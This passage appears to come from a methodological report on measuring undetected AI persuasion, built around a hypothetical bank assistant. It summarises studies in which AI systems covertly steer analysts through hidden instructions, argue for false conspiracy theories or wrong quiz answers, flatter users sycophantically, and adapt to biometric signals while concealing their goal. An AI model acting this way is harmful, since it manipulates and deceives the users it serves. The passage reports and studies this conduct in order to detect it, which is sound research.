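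The test also addresses a problem that most studies of undetected influence don't have. Ana can report her current view of the account, and her reaction times would not show that the view is new or where it came from.

### Answers that please the researcher

A saver who has just heard ten minutes of praise for the fixed-term account may guess that the researcher expects a high rating, and oblige. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, show when such demand effects distort a comparison. Let D be the amount by which guesses about the researcher shift a group's average answer. Then

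measured difference = real effect + D (leaning chat) − D (even-handed chat).

If both groups are equally eager to please in the same direction, the two terms cancel. In a persuasion experiment they may not, because only participants who talk to the leaning assistant get hints from its arguments about what the researcher is looking for. Random assignment can't remove this bias, since the treatment itself creates the difference in hints.

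The remedy is to add hints on purpose and measure how much they change the ratings. The researcher tells a random third of each group that participants are expected to rate the account lower than they normally would, tells another third that participants are expected to rate it higher, and gives the rest no hint. The averages below are invented.

| | Hint: lower | No hint | Hint: higher |
|---|---|---|---|
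| Leaning assistant | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| Even-handed assistant | 48 | 50 | 51 |

Without hints, the lean appears to add 10 points. The lower bound is the score of the leaning group that heard "lower" minus that of the even-handed group that heard "higher", or 58 − 51 = 7. The opposite pairing gives the upper bound, 62 − 48 = 14. Eagerness to please could therefore explain at most three of the ten points. Sampling error adds uncertainty of about three points either way to the lower bound, given 500 people in each of the six cells and an SD of 25.

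The bounds hold if the spoken hint is at least as strong as what people had already guessed, and if people don't respond to it by doing the opposite. De Quidt and colleagues tested the second condition by having people do a task twice, with a strong hint the second time. About 65% moved toward the hint, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved away from it.

Their experiments covered eleven standard tasks from economics, with about 19,000 participants. Groups given opposite mild hints differed by only 0.13 SD on average. With strong hints, which told participants they would be doing the researchers a favour, the gap grew to 0.6 SD. In a typing task, pay clearly raised effort whichever hints were used to estimate the effect, by between 0.67 and 0.75 SD with the mild hints and between 0.23 and 1.21 SD with the strong ones.

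Mild hints can shift outcomes even when real money is involved. One of the tasks most sensitive to them, with a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 SD, was deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger, which resembles the charity donations in the persuasion studies. A researcher who uses donations because they seem harder to fake than opinions should bound the effect of hints on them too.

Experimenter demand effects are often small in surveys. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the study was meant to show. This did not change the measured effects, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis changed them only sometimes. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that participants who were told the hypothesis believed the study was testing it but answered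 no differently. In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

There are two reasons for caution with AI persuasion. These experiments mostly used questionnaires and games, and people may find it harder to stay unmoved after a long, friendly chat than after reading a page. Experimenter demand can also distort small effects more easily than large ones. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* found that strong hints could not erase or reverse well-established effects, but could produce a false effect in large online samples where the true effect was zero.

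The study by Velez and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose opposite mild hints would shift answers by 0.13 SD in each group, making the bounds 0.26 SD wide. The 0.36 SD effect of one openly persuasive chat would then be at least 0.10 SD, while the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion could be zero. But the study's design makes demand effects less likely to bias the smaller estimate. The 3,160 participants had already used the chatbot for four weeks before the persuasion began, and the covert version brought up basic income only when it fitted the conversation. If people in the two groups had much the same idea of what the researchers expected, the demand effects would largely cancel.

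### When to measure again

An effect measured a minute after the chat may be gone by the time Ana visits the bank. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the fundraisers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

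The first effect may have been real even though it faded. People forget arguments and come across new ones, and their first answers may also have contained some politeness that wore off. Politeness is unlikely to explain the remaining 1.9 points, since few people would still be trying to please a researcher ten months later. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the 11-point drop came from politeness wearing off and how much came from forgetting.

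Effects can also grow over time. Ana might open the account and then look for reasons to be glad she did, or she might remember the claim about inflation after forgetting that a bank's assistant made it. Further chats with the same assistant could add to the effect of the first. An effect can also only appear to grow if savers who disliked the assistant ignore the second survey, so the researcher should compare the same people at both points.

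Two measurements can show that an effect has faded, but not when. If the researcher randomly assigns each saver to one follow-up, after a day, a week, a month or six months, comparing the groups shows how the effect declines over time, and no earlier follow-up can affect anyone's answer. Which follow-up dates matter most depends on the decision being studied. If savers usually choose an account on the evening of the chat, the immediate effect matters most, because a two-year deposit stays in place even after Ana's opinion has drifted back to 45.

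### Choosing among the outcomes

For the bank's assistant, a sensible minimum is a hidden multi-item scale and one real choice, both named in advance as main outcomes. The scale can detect small shifts among all savers, and the choice shows whether the lean affects what they do with their money. With customers' consent, researchers could get the choice from the bank's records and check months later who paid the penalty to withdraw early.

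| Outcome | What it captures | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-item attitude scale | How far current views have moved | Low, plus an earlier survey for the pre-test | People answer to please, and the shift may not lead to action |
| Paid choice with one better option | Whether the lean changes decisions, and for better or worse | Moderate: a carefully built task and payments | Stakes too small to resemble the real decision |
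| Donation | Willingness to give up money | Moderate: every participant needs a bonus | Sensitive to hints about what the researcher wants |
| Petition signature | Willingness to act under one's own name | Low, but needs a real petition and a debriefing | Can rise among existing supporters with no change of mind |
| Later unaided writing | Which facts and arguments stayed with the person, and which are missing | High: several raters must read every text | Raters disagree, and many texts favour neither side |
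| Implicit Association Test | Speed of associating the option with good or bad | Low, with suitable software | Noisy scores whose changes don't carry over to behaviour |
| Bank records | What people did with their own money | Low for the bank, hard for outsiders to obtain | Few customers act, so small effects stay hidden |

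## Measuring whether people noticed

Suppose the savers' ratings and deposits show that the bank's assistant moved them towards the fixed-term account. The influence is undetected only if the savers also failed to notice it, so researchers have to measure awareness as carefully as the effect. If they measure the effect with a pre-test, several questions and a control arm but check awareness with one yes-or-no question, they will miss some of the people who noticed, and participants will look less aware than they were.

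### Asking without giving the answer away

Every question about noticing gives the person a hint, so psychologists ask open questions first and specific ones last, in a sequence they call a funnel. By this point Ana has given her rating and her reasons for it. She answers the questions below on separate screens and can't go back.

| Question | What it can pick up | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
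| What do you think this study was about? | Suspicion of persuasion before anyone has raised it | She may type "AI and banking" to get to the next screen |
| Did the assistant favour one of the accounts? If so, which? | Noticing the lean | Some people suspect any bank, and some guess |
| Has your view of the fixed-term account changed since the first survey? | Noticing the change | She may infer a change from the previous question |
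| What caused the change? (An empty box, then a list that includes the assistant) | Attribution | The list may suggest causes she had not considered |
| Did the assistant try to steer you? | Recognising an attempt to persuade | The wording invites suspicion |

Few people will mention persuasion when first asked, but others may have noticed it too. After the photograph card trick, asking whether anything had seemed odd added only one detection, while more direct questions added many.

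The second question has to ask which account the assistant favoured. If the assistant was pushing the fixed-term account and a saver says it favoured the easy-access one, she has not noticed the lean, but a yes-or-no question would count her as aware. A small bonus for the right answer encourages people who noticed the lean to report it, even if they felt it would be rude.

The researcher should check the third answer against the recorded ratings. If Ana went from 45 to 70 and says her view has not changed, she missed the change, but Ben would be right to say the same if he stayed at 40. Counting everyone who answers "no" would combine people who missed a change with people whose views stayed the same.

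Researchers can also measure noticing with a scale made up of several ratings. Ana could rate from 0 to 100 how balanced the assistant was, how fully it explained the drawbacks of each account, and how much it seemed to want her to choose one of them. Averaging the answers reduces noise, as it does for attitudes.

### Suspicion without a lean

Suppose 30% of the savers who used the leaning assistant say it tried to steer them, and 22% of those who used the even-handed assistant say the same, perhaps because they distrust banks or took the question as a hint. The lean itself then accounts for only 8 percentage points of the 30%. Without the control arm's answers, researchers could mistake the full 30% for savers who noticed the lean.

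Signal detection theory turns the two percentages into a measure of how well people can tell the assistants apart. It assumes that each saver forms an impression of how pushy the assistant was and says "yes" if that impression passes some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that both groups have the same threshold.

If 22% of the even-handed group say yes, the threshold lies 0.77 SD above that group's average impression. If 30% of the leaning group say yes, it lies only 0.52 SD above theirs. The leaning group's average must therefore be 0.25 SD higher. This distance is the sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

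d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.22) = −0.52 − (−0.77) = 0.25.

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means that people can't tell the assistants apart. At 0.25, the savers as a group noticed something, but very little. A random saver from the leaning group would find their assistant pushier than a random saver from the even-handed group would find theirs 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

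Sensitivity is useful because the excess in percentage points depends on how readily people say yes. If a more suggestive question led 50% of the even-handed group to say yes, the same d′ of 0.25 would produce 60% in the leaning group. The excess would grow from 8 points to 10, though the savers would be no better at spotting the lean. If 10% of the leaning group and 2% of the even-handed group said yes, the excess would also be 8 points, but d′ would be 0.77, about three times as high.

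A control arm can also change how we interpret other ratings. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8% of people found the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, while Nonalgorithmic reports 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Without that comparison, the people who rated the first adviser helpful would seem not to have noticed its hidden aim.

When two assistants lean in opposite directions, each group of users can serve as the other's control. Suppose 60% of the people whose assistant favoured the fixed term say it favoured the fixed term, and 45% of the people whose assistant favoured easy access say the same of theirs. The 15-point difference measures noticing just as the difference in choices measures influence, so the researcher can compare it directly with the lean's 25-point effect on which account people chose.

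### When the difference is not significant

With 100 savers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point excess runs from −4 to +20 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with one saver in five having noticed the lean. The result therefore doesn't show that participants were unaware of it. A small study with a vague question will nearly always seem to show unawareness, because it has little power to detect a difference.

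In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (2016), Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks reviewed 73 studies of a visual search task in which people get faster at finding a target when its surroundings repeat. Most of the studies' tests found no significant sign that people recognised the repeated layouts, so researchers had taken the learning to be unconscious. The pooled results showed that people recognised the layouts better than chance.

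To support a claim that people didn't notice the influence, a researcher has to decide beforehand how much noticing would be too little to matter, then show that the true figure is probably below that limit. Suppose the limit is a difference of 5 percentage points between groups in how many savers say the assistant tried to steer them. If the lean actually has no effect on this, and 22% of each group say so, the study needs about 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction.

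### Sorting people into aware and unaware

A researcher might instead drop everyone who said the assistant favoured an account and check whether the assistant still influenced the rest. Shanks (2017) explained in *Regressive research* how this can make an unconscious effect appear where none exists. A person's answer depends partly on what she noticed and partly on chance, such as how she understood the word "favour". The people who seem least aware therefore include some who did notice but whose answers happened to come out low. If the group answered again, their scores would tend to rise towards the average.

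Suppose that 400 of 1,000 savers who used the leaning assistant noticed the lean, and that it moved only those 400, by 20 points each, because they took it as the bank's recommendation. There is then no unconscious influence. When the researcher asks whether the assistant favoured an account, 60% of those who noticed say yes, as do 10% of those who did not.

| | Say no | Say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
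| Noticed the lean and moved 20 points | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Did not notice and did not move | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Average movement | 4.6 points | 16 points | 8 points |

The 700 people who say no appear unaware, and they moved by 4.6 points on average. With 1,000 savers in the control arm and an SD of 25, the confidence interval for that effect is about 2 to 7 points. The researcher would report a significant effect on unaware people, even though all of it came from the 160 who had noticed but said no. Recruiting more savers would make this false result look more certain.

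Being persuaded can also change whether people say they noticed the influence. A saver who has come to prefer the fixed-term account may find praise for it fair. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people were much less likely to notice the assistant's bias when it agreed with them. The savers who say they didn't notice may therefore include a disproportionate number whom the assistant persuaded. They also no longer match the control arm, because random assignment made only the full groups comparable.

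One remedy is to check the sorting with a second measure. Suppose the researcher also asks savers to bet a small bonus on which account the assistant favoured, and this question has the same error rates as the first. Among the 700 who said no, 96 of the 160 who had noticed would pick the favoured account, as would 54 of the other 540. That makes 150 people, or 21%, compared with 10% in the control arm, so the supposedly unaware group still contains people who noticed. The check works only if the two questions fail for different reasons. Someone who hides her suspicion when answering one survey question will probably hide it when answering a similarly worded one.

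It is safer not to sort people into those who noticed and those who didn't. For the e-book shoppers, subtracting everyone who reported bias from the size of the effect required no guess about which individuals had noticed, but this works only for large effects. If the lean raised the share of savers choosing the fixed term by 20 points and 30% said the assistant had tried to steer them, the calculation would establish nothing, because those 30% could account for the whole effect. Subtracting only the 8-point excess would leave 12 points, but that assumes the other 22% noticed nothing, and some of them may distrust every bank and have correctly suspected this one.

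Researchers can also vary awareness by telling a random half of the savers, before the chat, which account the assistant favours. Comparing the two halves shows whether knowing about the lean changes its effect, but not how many people in the other half noticed it on their own.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts might seem better placed than bank customers to notice where their decisions come from. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that professionals who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect.

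Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimating what an advisory programme had done for the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the programme or end it. Along the way they had to make four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
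- which of two standard methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the evidence was clearly against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

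Across the four analytical choices, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. By the follow-rate formula (2 × 0.86 − 1), that is an effect of 72 percentage points. Even if each analyst's four choices gave no more information than one, the interval would be about plus or minus 19 points. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also reports that when the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

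The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so the result is inconclusive. The earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore reason soundly from her results and still reach a recommendation that those four coin flips had determined.

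Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance, and that analysts who followed that position every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

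### What the analysts missed

The analysts' accurate recall of their decisions rules out the failure seen in the busing study, where students misremembered their earlier opinions. But someone can remember choosing yield per hectare without knowing why she chose it. The low rate of mentions concerns this separate question of attribution.

That rate is weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears. A request to justify a statistical choice calls for statistical reasons, and "the agent suggested it" is not one. An analyst may know where an argument came from and repeat it because she thinks it is good. When asked about ownership, 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so many more people gave the agent some credit than mentioned it unprompted. To measure attribution, a researcher would have to ask where the idea for each choice came from before anyone mentions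 influence.

The answers also need a comparison, because all 50 analysts worked with an agent that took sides. We don't know from the 15% how often people mention an agent that sets out both options. If that share were also 15%, leaving the agent out would be a habit of professional writing, unrelated to the lean. The repeated arguments need a baseline too, since a competent analyst might think of the standard case for yield per hectare without help, although coincidence is a poor explanation for the nearly verbatim repetitions.

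The agent also recommended its option openly. Its influence lay in "making the case for only one option", as Herdağdelen and colleagues put it. The analysts could not see that the option had been picked by a coin flip, and they had no particular reason to suspect it. Not suspecting this is different from not noticing that the agent had a preference.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The difference matters for awareness, because an analyst with an hour to finish a job for an imaginary cooperative might knowingly accept any defensible suggestion. The agent would then have changed her behaviour but not her mind, and she would have noticed the change.

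Some of the figures fit that description. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The high rate of switching is better evidence of persuasion because those analysts gave up a view of their own, though some may have done so to avoid an argument. A follow-up without the agent could distinguish persuasion from going along. If the analysts received a similar dataset a few weeks later and the original coin flips still predicted their choices, the arguments had probably convinced them. If the coin flips no longer predicted their choices, the analysts had either gone along the first time or been persuaded only briefly.

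The trial used one task, made-up data and a single agent that was explicitly told to favour particular options. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. People might defer less on a subject they know well. But the agent would not have been neutral without its instructions. In a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs when nobody had told it what to favour, so analysts who use it in ordinary work may all be getting arguments for the same options.

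Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so they could in principle have shaped it around early results. This can't explain the main finding, because even if those 17 people had followed the agent in every analytical choice, the other 33 would still have followed it in about 79% of theirs, an effect of 58 points. The late registration matters more for results where a different analysis could change the conclusion, such as the effect on the final recommendation.

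### When ratings of a chat and its effect come apart

Some researchers ask people how persuasive a chat was and treat the answer as a guide to its influence. In three recent experiments, people's opinions did not correspond to how they experienced the conversation.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model argued for one side or the other, or had no assigned side. A control group recorded their views without talking to it. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). An AI model, checked beforehand against human coding, classified the transcripts.

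| | Argued "not far enough" | No assigned side | Argued "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion compared with the control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the model offered new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| Conversations coded as sycophantic | 87% | 98% | 87% |

The model that argued "not far enough" moved people more than twice as much as the one that argued "too far". It also argued better. When someone disagreed with the "too far" model, it addressed their reasons only about a quarter of the time and otherwise tended to hedge or change the subject. Yet participants' persuasiveness ratings did not detectably differ between the three versions of the model.

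Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it was sycophantic, meaning that it avoided any real challenge to their position, but their opinions moved no further in those conversations than in the others. The lack of a difference in opinion change is uncertain because nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, leaving few for comparison. The interval of about half a point either way is wide enough to include an effect larger than that of the version with no assigned side. Frantzi and colleagues also did not assign sycophancy at random, so the participants who got it may have differed from the rest.

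The control group had no conversation to rate, and even the version with no assigned side shifted opinions, so the ratings can't be compared with ratings of a chat that left opinions unchanged. People who rate how persuasive the arguments were are also judging the assistant, rather than reporting whether their own opinions changed. A saver can call a sales pitch persuasive even though it didn't change her mind, or weak even though it did.

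Agreement at the end of a chat is no better a measure of the assistant's influence on the user, because the assistant may be the one that changed position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement by an AI or debate a controversial topic with a chatbot, which in some cases had information about their background. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Personalisation increased both shifts. Measuring the chatbot's influence by how much closer the two positions ended up would therefore badly overestimate it.

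In their exit survey, Jiang and colleagues asked participants how similar the AI's position had been to their own at the start, how far the two agreed at the end, and how much their own opinion had changed. Researchers can check the first two answers against the transcript and the third against the recorded ratings to find out whether a participant who misjudged the conversation lost track of the AI's position or of her own.

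Telling people about an influence can also change how they rate it without changing its effect. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In one conversation in each half of the session, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size from the headset, with instructions to adapt its arguments to their apparent state. Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants for the first time that the chatbot could read these signals.

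Before that announcement, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Afterwards the gap was 0.33 points, and ratings were lower overall. But opinions moved towards the chatbot about as much in the second half as in the first. Over the whole session, they moved 0.57 points further when it had the signals than without them.

The announcement always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or practice could explain the drop in ratings. The finding that opinion movement did not fall is also weak, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a difference of half a point. Wei and colleagues propose comparing separate groups of people who do and don't know about the sensing.

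The study's design already includes a control for noticing. In one of the two later conversations, participants knew that the chatbot could read their signals, but it received none. Researchers could ask after each of those conversations whether the chatbot had used the signals. Comparing the answers would show whether people could detect the adaptation or only knew that it was possible. At least one participant had trouble telling: "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

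## Telling steering from ordinary learning

Suppose an experiment shows that the bank's assistant moved savers towards the fixed-term account and that most of them didn't notice. Ordinary learning, which isn't steering, can produce the same result. A saver may hear that easy-access rates can fall at any time, find that a good reason to choose the fixed-term account, and hold the view a month later without remembering where she got it.

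To tell steering from ordinary learning, researchers can check whether people ended up worse off, whether their change of view lasts once they know which way the assistant leaned, whether the change resembles what careful discussion produces, and which tactics the assistant used. Each check rests on a disputable assumption.

### Worse off by a standard fixed in advance

When a question has a right answer, researchers can record it beforehand and count how many people end up getting it wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was randomly assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. People chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the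 time when it was wrong. Because each question had only two options, accuracy was 88.6% in the first case and about 54% in the second. Compared with taking the quiz alone, truthful persuasion raised accuracy and deceptive persuasion lowered it.

Studies have to report the results for good and bad advice separately. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 60.8% of the chatbot's users chose the better provider, averaged over good and bad advice, which is close to the 63.7% who did so without advice. Reporting only that average would have shown almost no harm.

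"Worse off" also needs a comparison. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that we should judge chatbots' effect on people and society against what people would otherwise have been doing. If savers would otherwise have picked an account from an advert, even a biased assistant might improve their choices. That wouldn't excuse the bias, since an even-handed assistant might have improved them more.

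Changes in belief can also be checked against the facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, and they rated the model about equally biased whichever side it argued. So neither the size of the shift nor people's ratings would have shown which group the model had misled.

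Checking the assistant's facts helps, but it can't replace checking whether people's beliefs end up accurate. When Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. But belief still rose, and nearly all the theories were false. The remaining false claims may explain part of the rise, but a one-sided selection of true facts can also mislead.

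All this assumes that the researcher's standard is right for the people in the study. That is easy to defend for a quiz or a fund with higher fees, but harder for the "best" options that Sabour and colleagues wrote for quarrels between friends. Which account is better for Ana depends on when she will need the money. A bad result also doesn't prove that someone was steered. If Ana hears both options described fairly, chooses the fixed term and then pays the penalty because her boiler breaks, she is worse off even though nobody steered her.

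### Telling people about the lean

Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so a researcher can instead tell people what the assistant is trying to do and see whether it still changes their opinions. This assumes that people would keep a view based on good reasons and drop one that depended on a hidden aim.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with a language model, some participants read that such models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then argued about housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions, usually against the participant's first answer. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take.

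In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two notices among 1,500 British participants, who all talked to the same persuasive chatbot. A third of them saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

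In both studies, the model's task was to win people over to an assigned side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They instructed it to be persuasive but truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Before the conversation, some of the 2,144 participants read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Democrats and Republicans got opposite warnings.

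| Study | What people learned before the chat | Effect on the shift in views |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade, and may select its facts | Cut by 46% |
| Orchinik and Rand | The same, plus the side it would take | No detectable further cut |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | None detected (13.1 points against 12.6) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Cut by half (6.3 points against 12.6) |
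| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased, with no direction given | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the opposing party | Cut by 28% in the strongest version |

The label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Learning that a chatbot is meant to persuade them gives people a reason to argue back, and in the British study, those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more.

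Orchinik and Rand's headline figure, a 48% reduction across all the warnings, is a rough estimate. It is an average of percentages from 32 subgroups. When the results are pooled in points, the reduction is 2.1, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 without a warning. The two averages weight the subgroups differently, and the 8.4 could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 16.3. The 8.4 also includes some drift that the AI didn't cause, since people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. The warned and unwarned groups share that drift, so the evidence that warnings help is still sound.

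Other warnings have done little. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested warnings in its co-writing experiments, and Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Among the e-book shoppers, the warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored title by only 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

No experiment has established why the results differ. The wording of the warning may matter, since telling people that an assistant is biased doesn't tell them that it is trying to persuade them. But the e-book shoppers did learn that the chatbot would promote some products. They may have had less reason to resist because they had no opinion on the books to defend. In the co-writing task, people put the assistant's arguments into their own essays, which may have made those arguments harder to discount than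 if they had only read them in a chat.

### What a surviving shift means

If savers still prefer the fixed-term account after learning that the bank's assistant favoured it, they may have weighed the assistant's arguments and accepted them. Alternatively, they may want to correct for its bias but be unable to, because they know that it left things out without knowing what they were.

The e-book experiment shows how hard it is to decide between these explanations. People kept their chosen book over a dollar about equally often whether or not the assistant had pushed a title, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the full explanation at the end led some of them to take the dollar instead, and this was just as common among those who had seen the warning and labels throughout. The labels had therefore left out something that mattered to some shoppers, so a shift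 in choices that persists despite labels may persist only because the labels are uninformative.

A fuller correction can have a much larger effect. Costello and colleagues used an AI chat to argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants they had been misled and used a second AI chat to rebut the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first chat. But the rebuttal was itself a persuasive chat, so the drop doesn't show that people abandoned the earlier shift in belief as soon as they learned of the deception. In people who had not heard the case for a theory, a single chat against it lowered belief by about 12 points.

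In the savings account example, a researcher could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning users to groups and disclosing a different amount of information to each group after the chat. The ratings below are invented.

| What savers learn after the chat | Leaning assistant | Even-handed assistant | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Which account, if any, the assistant favoured | 58 | 50 | 8 |
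| That, plus the main facts about both accounts | 51 | 50 | 1 |

Eight of the ten points remain after the simple disclosure, and the savers appear to endorse their new view. Seven of those eight points disappear once the savers see the missing facts, so most of what looked like endorsement was a failure to correct their view. If the last row had also shown an eight-point effect, endorsement would be the better explanation, although some savers might be keeping their earlier rating to stay consistent.

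To test whether people would stand by a view they have already formed, researchers have to make the disclosure after the chat. A warning beforehand changes the conversation. In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Disclosing first instead shows how well people resist when forewarned, which matters for protecting them.

A shift that shrinks after a warning is also ambiguous. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that 34.4% of people fully reversed their misconception without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning, although the model was instructed to be truthful in both cases. The warning made people reject sound corrections because of their view of the source. Treating the drop in persuasion as proof of steering would have meant mistaking a fairly good economics lesson for steering.

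### What informed deliberation would produce

Researchers can ask whether informed people would have changed their views in the same way, instead of whether people stand by their new views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. This standard is attractive because people who disagree about tax or climate policy might still agree that deliberation of this kind is a fair way to change someone's mind.

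Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 that measured before-and-after opinions on 65 proposals about taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. They then recruited 4,088 Americans. Three-quarters discussed one group of proposals with one of six AI models instructed to act as a discussion partner, and the rest talked to a model about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the average change in the poll.

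The two tended to go in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for both the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and the other political proposals (p = 0.02). The six models had similar effects. No association was detectable among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been easier to miss.

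The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats left it about the same. Opinions also spread out slightly after the chats, though not detectably more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a roomful of strangers is less likely to do, but they did not test this. Chats and polls can therefore produce the same average shift while changing individuals' opinions in quite different ways.

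A deliberative poll is also open to dispute as a standard. Someone has to choose the briefing material and the experts, and a critic who distrusts those choices has no reason to accept the result. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. An assistant might do better than the poll, for instance by mentioning an important fact the briefing omitted, and the comparison would then count against the assistant.

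None of the models had instructions to favour a side, so we don't know whether the benchmark would detect one that did. An assistant that pushed every user towards renewable energy might score well because the people in the polls had moved that way too. Repeating the study with two models that lean in opposite directions would show whether the score distinguishes a slanted discussion from a fair one.

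### Tactics in the transcript

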